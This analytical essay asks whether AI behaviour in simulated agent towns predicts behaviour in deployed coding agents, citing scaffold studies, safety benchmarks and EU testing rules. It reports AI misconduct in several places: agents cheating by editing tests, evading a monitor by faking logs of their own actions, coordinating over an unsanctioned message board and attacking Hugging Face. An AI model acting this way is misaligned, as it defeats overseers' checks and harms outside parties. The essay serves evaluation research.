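Memory used to be one of the clearest differences between a town and a product, but the gap has narrowed. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex now has a memory pipeline that an agent maintains across sessions. Nine of the eleven harnesses can load "skills", files of reusable instructions, and one of the nine, Hermes, improves its own skills. Some consumer chat assistants, including ChatGPT, also carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next. A model in a product can therefore build up a history, as Isabella did in Smallville.

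The software finds that history differently, however. Smallville's scaffold relied partly on embeddings, but none of the eleven harnesses retrieves code that way. They search for matching text or file names, or load notes from set locations. The contents differ too. A coding agent may store the command that runs the tests, whereas Kade in Emergence World had memories of an arsonist.

Forecasts about products are also difficult because the products keep changing. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of the harnesses with their versions from April 2026 and found that rules about behaviour were moving out of the prompts and into configuration settings. Developers were also copying one another's products. For example, Codex had adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks, the points where users can attach their own code. If the products keep converging, a result from one may become a better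 guide to the others, though not necessarily to a town.

### From questionnaires to towns

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young developed their argument about scaffold-generalization to criticise questionnaires. In one of their examples, a bare model reads in a questionnaire that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to answer whether it would. An agent at that company would more likely find the news in a cheerful e-mail about an upgrade, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out what the e-mail implied or suggest copying as an option.

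The paper groups the differences between the two cases into inputs, outputs, continual interaction and internal processing. It does not discuss towns, so using these categories to compare a town with a product extends its argument.

Deployed agents get messier *inputs* than town characters do. A Smallville character's prompts are longer than a questionnaire, but the software writes most of them in one tidy format, as short sentences about people and places. By contrast, Koc and colleagues built 100 everyday tasks for agents, most of them set in a folder of files, with a median of 188 files per task. Some folders contain outdated notices or phishing e-mails. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a clinic appointment, but the agent must not mention the entry in its reply. A model might keep a neighbour's secret in a town, where the secret is the subject of the conversation,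 and still paste that calendar entry into an e-mail.

The *outputs* of town agents and deployed agents overlap only partly. Emergence World had tools for punching and arson, which a coding agent lacks, while a coding agent can delete files or publish software. Agents in both settings can lie, ignore instructions and take more than their share of a resource. Town results are more likely to predict these behaviours than behaviour that depends on the town's special tools.

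*Continual interaction* is the weakest of the four objections when applied to a town, because agents there interact often. But in a single-model town, the responses an agent receives come from copies of the same model, while a coding agent receives them from a person and from error messages. A model's readiness to retaliate has few chances to show when it interacts only with a compiler.

*Internal processing* differs because each scaffold structures the model's reasoning for a different task. Smallville's scaffold had the model reflect and draw general conclusions about Klaus's research and Maria's interests. A coding scaffold is more likely to have the model plan an edit or review a failed test.

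A list of differences shows only that a forecast might fail. A wind tunnel differs from the sky in many ways, but engineers can still use it to predict how a wing will behave because they know which differences matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young do cite evidence, but much of it concerns ability. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent, which is little help in predicting whether the model would lie. They add that there would be little reason to develop scaffolds if a bare model's answers already revealed their effects. This argument is also more convincing for ability, because developers could build a scaffold that fixes more bugs without changing the model's honesty.

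Two studies of harmful behaviour that they cite are more relevant. In one, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out inside an agent scaffold. In the other, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Both studies compare chat with agents, and a town's inhabitants are already agents. This evidence is therefore a reason to prefer a town to a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that a town's results carry over to deployed assistants and coding agents.

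Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young name a further assumption, *situation-generalization*, that behaviour in the tested situations extends to other situations in the real world. Moving a model from a town to a product changes both the scaffold and the situation. If a model steals credits in a town but behaves well as a coding agent, the reason could be the new scaffold or the lack of credits to steal. Experiments that change only the scaffold cannot test the effect of the situation.

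### Success at the same tasks

Most such experiments measure how many tasks an agent completes. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every question three times under each of three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop, the second had the model write a complete plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

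Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for the strongest models. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A software fault had spoiled some of the Anthropic models' runs, and excluding those runs raised the gap to 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the test. On the easier questions, excluding the spoiled runs reduced Opus's gap from 13 points to 3. The prediction therefore failed on the harder questions but had some support on the easier ones.

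These gaps should be read with some caution. Each is the difference between the highest and lowest of three scores, which can never be negative, so chance alone would produce a gap of a few points, perhaps most of GPT-5.5's. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool, so part of any difference from ReAct may come from the tools. Starace also ran all the models with extended reasoning switched off.

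In an appendix to *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare which of 300 software problems each of five leading open-source coding scaffolds solves with GPT-4o. At least one scaffold solved 184 of the problems and the best solved 147, but only 52 were solved by all five. That overlap is strikingly small, though GPT-4o is an old model and a current one would solve many more problems.

Hao and colleagues conclude that different scaffolds lead a model to solve different sets of problems. But part of this pattern would appear even if the scaffolds were identical, because models vary between attempts. Suppose a single scaffold has a 60 per cent chance of solving each of 150 problems. Each of five runs would solve about 90 problems. At least one run would solve about 148 of the problems, but all five would solve only about 12. A fair test would compare five different scaffolds with five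 runs of the same one. The scaffolds did differ in quality, since the best solved 28 more problems than the runner-up, which is too large a gap to be explained by chance.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reduces some of this noise by repeating each case three times. It tested each model with the harness from its own family and with Inspect, a general testing framework. A case counted as solved if at least two of the three attempts succeeded. Qwen's results differed between the two harnesses on 134 of 570 cases. It solved 75 of these with only one harness and 59 with only the other, so the totals differed by only 16. A stable average can therefore hide many changes in individual cases, which are what matter when a failure is rare but serious.

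### Does the model or the harness matter more?

*ShellBench* has the closest thing to a full crossed design. Koc and colleagues ran twelve models in five harnesses, with one pairing missing, for a total of 53,100 attempts. The models' average pass rates ranged from 18.8 to 62.5 per cent, while the harnesses' averages ranged only from 42.9 to 45.2 per cent. (Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, the harness that came first, but its lead over the runner-up was a hundredth of a point.)

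The published pass rates can be split in the same way as the invented example of two models in a town and a coding scaffold. Among the eleven models that ran in every harness, the model accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance between model-harness pairings, the harness for 0.4 per cent, and the interaction, including noise, for about 4 per cent. These shares depend on the sample, which ranges from a model that passes fewer than one attempt in five to models that pass more than three in five. The split is different for somebody choosing between the three best models.

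| Pass rate (%) | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |

In this table, the model accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance, the harness for about 55 per cent and their interaction for about 43 per cent. Astra beats Fable by 4.7 points in Codex but loses by 7.6 points in Claude Code. The harness can therefore decide which of two strong models scores higher, although it hardly affects how a strong model ranks against a weak one.

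Some of these differences come from habits rather than ability. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant and name the files that supported its choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the agent left out a source. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. Nine attempts per scaffold is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that a scaffold can affect how a model reports its work even when the decision stays the same.

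### Cheating under different scaffolds

Task success is only indirect evidence about how a model tends to behave. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) directly measured agents' tendency to cheat. It altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification and instructed the agents to follow the specification. An agent could then pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

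Each set of tasks had a minimal scaffold and a fuller one with tools for editing files and running code. Most models cheated more with the fuller scaffold. On one set, the fuller scaffold also made them better at the original, honest tasks, so greater skill may be part of the explanation. Another cause, Zhong and colleagues suspect, is that developers trained the models mostly in scaffolds with tools, which would make cheating more likely there. If so, a model could behave better in an unfamiliar town than in the product its developer trained it for.

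Smaller changes had larger effects. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1 per cent with a strict one, which told it to stop and report faulty tests. Another OpenAI model, o3, also cheated less with the strict prompt, but still did so 33 per cent of the time. On a harder set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues kept the strict prompt and added a way for the model to end the task and call for a human. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These models are all from 2025, so the rates themselves are out of date.

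The methods each model used to cheat were more stable, and did not differ significantly between the scaffolds. GPT-5 and o3 used a variety of tricks on the harder tasks, whereas the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. Testing these models in one scaffold would have given some idea of how they would cheat in the other, but a poor idea of how often.

The option to give up may matter in products as well. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested how agents handle risky skills written by third parties. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a warning and abandoned the task in 38 per cent of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 22 per cent. Agents in Codex and Gemini CLI almost never did this. *OpenSkillRisk* attributes the difference to the harnesses, but the Claude models ran in Claude Code, so the difference could also come from the models. GLM 5.1 ran in both Codex and Claude Code, and in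 both it often gave a warning and then found a safe way to finish the task.

Written advice does not always change an agent's behavior. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), Kang, Li and colleagues had coding agents choose training data over several rounds. The agents mostly made small adjustments to one approach, even when the scaffold supplied a list of strategies or a collection of research papers. They explored new approaches when the scaffold required them to cite a published method in each round, implement it and adapt it.

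### Where safety results hold steady

Other experiments found that changing the scaffold made little difference. Gringras compared direct questions with a ReAct loop and with a group of cooperating agents, on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Averaged over the six models, the ReAct loop and the group of agents each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, and he had decided in advance that a change within 2 points was too small to matter. But the scaffold that split up the questions lowered the score by 7.3 points.

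A further experiment suggests why. Gringras again gave each question to several workers and combined their answers, but this time every worker saw the whole question. With open-ended questions, 837 of 1,100 answers were safe, compared with 843 when the model answered directly. With multiple-choice questions, the two totals were identical. So dividing the work among several calls did little harm as long as each call received the full question.

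Koc and colleagues found in *ShellBench* that the choice of harness had little effect on safety. More than half of the grading criteria concern harmful or prohibited steps, and in most tasks an attempt passed only if it met every criterion. The harnesses' similar average pass rates therefore reflect safety as well as correctness.

A model's weakness can also carry over from one harness to another. *ActBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in six harnesses for agents that work alongside a person, and exposed it to malicious content. The model was vulnerable in at least 73.7 per cent of malicious runs in every harness, although the harness affected its exposure to attacks on memory and credentials. Results differed more between models than between harnesses.

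Another apparent case of stability is less clear. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tests attacks made through the parts of a harness that retain information, and gives safer systems higher scores. Kimi K3 scored 43.3 overall in Kimi Code and 44.5 in Hermes. The two harnesses were also within 3 points of each other in three of the seven categories, but in another category the scores were 60 and 30. Kimi Code has no numerical score in two categories, so the two overall scores are not based on quite the same categories.

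### Where they change

*HarnessRisk* (2026) reports that attacks on the same model can succeed more than four times as often in one harness as in another. It concludes that evaluators should assess safety for each combination of model and harness rather than attribute it to the model alone. The variation between harnesses fits the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro if some models are vulnerable in almost every harness and others only in certain ones.

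*V³AST-Bench* (2026) found roughly this pattern among coding agents. Weaker models often caused harm in all three shared harnesses, while stronger models were more likely to cause harm in one harness and avoid it in another on the same task. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since a model that fails nearly everywhere has little room to vary. Even so, the result gives developers no reason to expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve. The pass rates in *ShellBench* don't either, since the gap between the best and worst harnesses was 11.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.2 points for the much weaker GPT-6 Luna.

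A model can also fail equally often in two harnesses but in different ways. On one group of cases in *From Evidence to Action*, the model GLM failed about two-thirds of the time in both of its harnesses. Nearly all of its failures in ZCode came from acting too early, while more than half of those in Inspect came from not acting at all. A researcher testing whether GLM is reckless would therefore have reached a different conclusion in each harness.

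The harness can also strongly influence everyday behaviour. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded how often agents took actions such as searching, editing and testing. It compared the mixtures of actions with a measure that is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for mixtures with nothing in common. For a given model, the mixtures from any two harnesses differed by 0.17 to 0.35. Two versions of the same model, one with further training, differed by at most 0.003 in the same harness. The versions were closely related, so this does not show that harnesses generally matter more than models. Some differences between harnesses are also unavoidable when their tools differ.

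### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measures the same tendency in the same model in both a town and a product, but they suggest which scaffold changes are likely to matter. Rearranging the loop had little effect on average safety scores when the model still received the same information. Changing the instructions, removing part of the question or adding a way out of the task had larger effects. Moving from Smallville to Codex changes the instructions, the information and the available actions at once, so the rate of a behaviour in the town is a poor predictor of its rate in the product.

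If two models behave very differently in a town, their ranking is more likely to hold in deployment. Only a large interaction effect would reverse the gap between Gemini's and Claude's crime rates in Emergence World's mixed town. Large shifts do occur, however. Grok's crime rate was much lower when it shared a town with other models.

A town may be a better guide to products in which several agents work together. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found more violations of safety boundaries when agents coordinated than when they worked alone. In every harness it tested, more than half of the agents committed at least one violation, most often when they used resources or passed information to one another. A test with one agent would miss the problems that arise when agents exchange information. So would Smallville, because its characters had no rules about what they could tell each other.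 A town could test for these problems if some residents had secrets to keep.

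## What can a developer conclude about a model before release?

Suppose a developer builds a town of ten agents who share a storeroom. Each agent has a personal access code, and the rules forbid using anyone else's. In every run, one agent's code ends up on the public noticeboard. The developer plans to release a new model, New, inside a coding agent that already uses an older model, Old. The developer runs the town twenty times with each model and gets the following invented results.

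| Runs in which at least one agent | New | Old |
|---|---|---|
| used another resident's code | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| deleted entries from the storeroom's log | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Both behaviours have a counterpart in the product, since a coding agent can also come across someone else's password or delete a record of what it did. The developer might conclude that New can misuse a code, that it is safer than Old, that it will misuse codes about 30 per cent of the time, or that it will not delete logs.

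### "It can do this"

A single case is enough to support the first conclusion if the developer can use the logs to trace the act to the model's output. A hard-coded fallback action, like those in the original Smallville software, would not be evidence about New.

The conclusion that New can misuse a code under some scaffold is safe partly because it claims so little. Akkil and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and others that a prompt of limited length can bring out any behaviour to which the untuned model gives some probability. The conclusion is therefore true of practically every model, and becomes informative only when the developer adds the conditions under which the misuse occurred. The theft is unsurprising if the agent's role description encouraged it to take whatever it could. But if the agent only had a deadline and a locked door, the developer should look for the same behaviour in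 the coding agent.

### "It is safer than the old one"

If the two models were equally prone to misuse codes, a difference as large as 6 against 14 would occur by chance about one time in forty. So New is probably better behaved in this town.

Whether the order holds in the product depends on how much of the 40-point gap is peculiar to the town. Call the average gap between the models across both scaffolds *A*, and the town's departure from that average *G*. With only two scaffolds, the product must depart from the average by the same amount in the other direction:

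$$\text{gap in the town} = A + G = 40, \qquad \text{gap in the product} = A - G$$

New stays ahead as long as *G* is below 20, meaning that interaction accounts for less than half of the gap in the town. That is a fairly generous margin, but a developer can't estimate *G* from the town alone.

New might also have stolen less because its agents rarely read the noticeboard. The developer can check this by counting only the runs in which an agent saw the code. Even then, the result covers only two behaviours. In Emergence World, the model with no crimes in its own town also had the most confirmed lies.

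### "It will do this at this rate"

New's agents misused a code in 30 per cent of towns, but that figure alone doesn't predict how often the released product will misuse one. To forecast that, a developer needs to know how often the model will come across a stray password, and how often it will use one when it does. The experiment can't be used to estimate the first rate, because its designers put a password in every town.

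Suppose a stray password turns up in one coding session out of 200. If a session with one were as likely as a town to end in misuse, it would happen in 0.3 × 1/200 of sessions, or about one in 670. But ten agents could see the noticeboard, and the coding agent works alone. If the ten acted independently, each with probability *p*, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{10} = 0.3, \qquad p \approx 0.035$$

and the forecast falls to about one session in 5,700. If the agents tended to act alike, the answer lies somewhere in between. The forecast can therefore be off by a factor of eight before anybody has considered the change of scaffold, which could easily have a larger effect.

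### "It will not do this"

No agent running New deleted log entries. With twenty independent runs, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

so the deletions could still happen in up to 14 per cent of towns. Getting this limit below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a deletion, and all of them would be runs of the town. A product with a million sessions a month could produce a thousand deletions at that rate.

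New's zero deletions are slightly more informative because Old made three, which shows that deletion was possible in the town and that something there could lead a model to do it. If neither model had deleted anything, the log might have been difficult to edit. The difference between three and zero could still be due to chance.

A model may also behave differently because the situation looks like a test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list this as a threat to situation-generalization. For example, a village of ten people with a password conveniently posted on the noticeboard looks a lot like a test.

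### An evaluation that became a town by accident

An OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 illustrates these distinctions. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws, and meant each agent to work alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared server. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

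Their scaffold differed from both a town's and a product's. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a test environment that gave agents their own isolated computers, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI had left out its products' system prompts, cyber safeguards and automatic review of actions to measure the most the models could do.

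OpenAI trains its frontier models to share work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes this training led agents to improvise message boards in this set-up, which nobody designed to be social. During training, agents had occasionally set up their own channels even when the tool was switched off. If OpenAI is right, the models learned a disposition under one scaffold and showed it under another, much as scaffold-generalization assumes.

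The rate seems to have depended heavily on the scaffold. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. The word "can" suggests a favourable case, and the harness and prompt changed together, so the figure does not show which mattered. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its investigation did not extend to checking the report's claims. Still, even if the true drop were only tenfold, a forecast for ChatGPT based on the July rate would have been far too high.

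The tasks mattered too. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved as intended. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board. A town experiment in which every errand is possible would have lacked the main pressure towards this behaviour.

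The same goes for deleting logs. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record to check how they had obtained their answers. They were wrong, but the assumption led them to work extensively on faking the record. The invented storeroom had no scorer, so New's agents had much less reason to tamper with its log.

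### Why run a town at all?

A developer cannot test the final product because there is no single final product. Coding harnesses change within months, and outside developers put the same model into software that its maker has never seen. A test that exactly matches today's product covers one scaffold among thousands, and that scaffold may not exist next year. A behaviour that appears in a strange town experiment might also appear in a strange product, since with enough outside developers, one may well recreate the conditions by accident.

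The July evaluation supports this argument. According to OpenAI, agents began improvising messages to each other in May, when one in a training run left a note on the shared server asking for a missing file. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious network activity to an evaluation whose agents were using that server as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals. A rule that only tests in a product's scaffold count as evidence would have made those signals even easier to dismiss.

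Some behaviour also requires a group. METR thinks the agents reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. In a town, a developer can create group situations deliberately, before customers are exposed to them. Akkil and colleagues say their platform can insert a malicious agent, send residents a phishing message or create a sudden shortage, and then record whether the damage spreads and how the population recovers.

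Developers can misread the results of a town experiment. A developer under pressure to release will be tempted to treat a calm town as clearance, even though the town may have lacked the tools, the motive or the number of agents that harmful behaviour needed. Alarming results may reflect the actions the town made available, such as the ready-made commands for punching and intimidating in Emergence World, and the developer could then spend weeks on a problem that cannot arise in a coding agent.

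Training the model until the town is calm may not solve the problem either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that alignment training has the same structural problem as their questionnaires, since good behaviour learned in one setting need not carry over to an agent in another. Training on the town would also spoil it as a test, because a calm run afterwards might only show that the model had learned how to behave there.

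These objections seem decisive against using a town to show that a model is safe to release. They are much weaker against using one to look for problems, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary investigation, while a false reassurance could put a dangerous product into use. When a town produces a bad result, a sensible developer would test whether the model does the same thing in the product's own scaffold.

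### What the EU code asks for

The European Union offers guidance on this point in a code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The CSET research centre at Georgetown University calls it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models. Signing the code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later.

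Under the code, signatories' tests of a model's capabilities and propensities should draw out as much as the relevant misusers could. The tests should also "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". Expected use includes integrations the provider is planning or considering. It also includes integrations the provider knows are used with similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model.

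OpenAI's July set-up, with its safeguards switched off, resembles the first kind of test. Neither misusers nor most customers are likely to build a Smallville, so a general-purpose town is a poor example of either kind. But under the code, providers identifying risks should also consider a model's propensity to collude with other AI systems, conflict with them or coordinate poorly with them. The code does not prescribe a multi-agent test for these propensities, but the two passages together suggest running several agents in the scaffold that customers will use.

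A signatory could still submit results from a town. The code requires *external validity*, meaning that a result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. It suggests that providers might show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real context, and how varied the environments are. Part of the audit card that Ye and colleagues propose for simulations is similar. A town differs in many ways from the setting where a coding agent works, and listing the differences would not make the result more predictive, but it would let a regulator see how much the provider was assuming.

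The code also lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model with respect to a particular risk, which exempts the provider from some duties, such as independent external evaluation. To qualify, the new model must not score higher on capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. It must raise no materially different risk scenario, and there must be no known difference in its propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. New's better result in the storeroom would not meet these conditions by itself, but a worse result might count against it. An alarming town result therefore also carries more weight than a calm one under the code.

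The code uses the word "model" more broadly than research papers do. It counts versions with access to different tools, or with different safeguards, as versions of the same model. A statement about "the model" under the code can therefore cover part of the scaffold too.

### A town made of the product

A better test would keep the shared world and replace the town's scaffold with the product's. For a coding agent, the world could be a simulated software company with a shared code repository, a list of tasks and a store of software packages. Each of the ten employees would be a complete copy of the product, working for a simulated customer. In light of the July evaluation, it would make sense to include some impossible tasks and a channel that the agents can use but are not supposed to.

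The developer would run this company at several levels of scaffolding, from very little to the full product, with at least two models at each level. The next table gives invented results for New and Old, again with twenty runs per cell. Each cell shows the number of runs in which at least one agent tried to use a colleague's password, then the number in which at least one succeeded.

| Scaffold | New: tried / succeeded | Old: tried / succeeded |
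|---|---|---|
| Minimal: the task and a command line | 9 / 9 | 13 / 13 |
| Adding the product's loop, tools and memory | 10 / 10 | 15 / 15 |
| Adding the product's standing instructions | 2 / 2 | 14 / 14 |
| Adding an automatic reviewer that can block actions | 2 / 0 | 13 / 1 |

Testing only the finished products would show almost no difference in successful misuse, with none for New and one for Old. The rows above show that they are safe for different reasons. New mostly stops attempting misuse once it has the instructions, while Old keeps trying and the reviewer catches it. An outside developer who buys access to New and writes different instructions might get results closer to the second row, and should know this before release.

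As in Smallville's ablation, the order of the steps could affect the result. The reviewer might have stopped New just as well without the instructions. One extra set of runs, with the reviewer but not the instructions, would show whether this is true.

This design takes 160 runs, plus 40 for the extra set. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including design and analysis. Fifteen-day runs like Emergence World's would take more than half of that, so the developer would have to run the companies in parallel or shorten the runs.

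The developer's conclusion should name the conditions of the test. For example, the developer could write, "In a simulated company of ten agents, with our October instructions and reviewer, no agent running New used a colleague's password in 20 runs, though agents tried in two. Without the instructions and the reviewer, agents tried in ten." A customer could work out from this, but not from "New is safe", which parts of the product to keep.

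### What it would still miss

Ten agents are too few for some kinds of group behaviour. METR says only that the July experiments used tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about one in seventeen joined the message board. At that rate, a company of ten agents would have an average of 0.6 who joined, and a conversation needs two. This estimate is optimistic because many of the real participants joined a board that others had already filled with messages.

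The test would also cover only one version of the model. OpenAI looked back at one of the training runs behind its research model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on, so a result from an early version would have understated the problem in a later one. Simulated customers are likely to be more predictable than real ones, who paste in odd files, change their minds and sometimes attack the system deliberately. The outside developers' scaffolds remain untested, although the lower rows give some idea of what to expect from them.

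A developer also has to analyze the results. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. They had to leave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. METR also found that the agents doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. A developer who runs 200 simulated companies will face a similar problem and may have to rely on one model to judge whether another behaved well.
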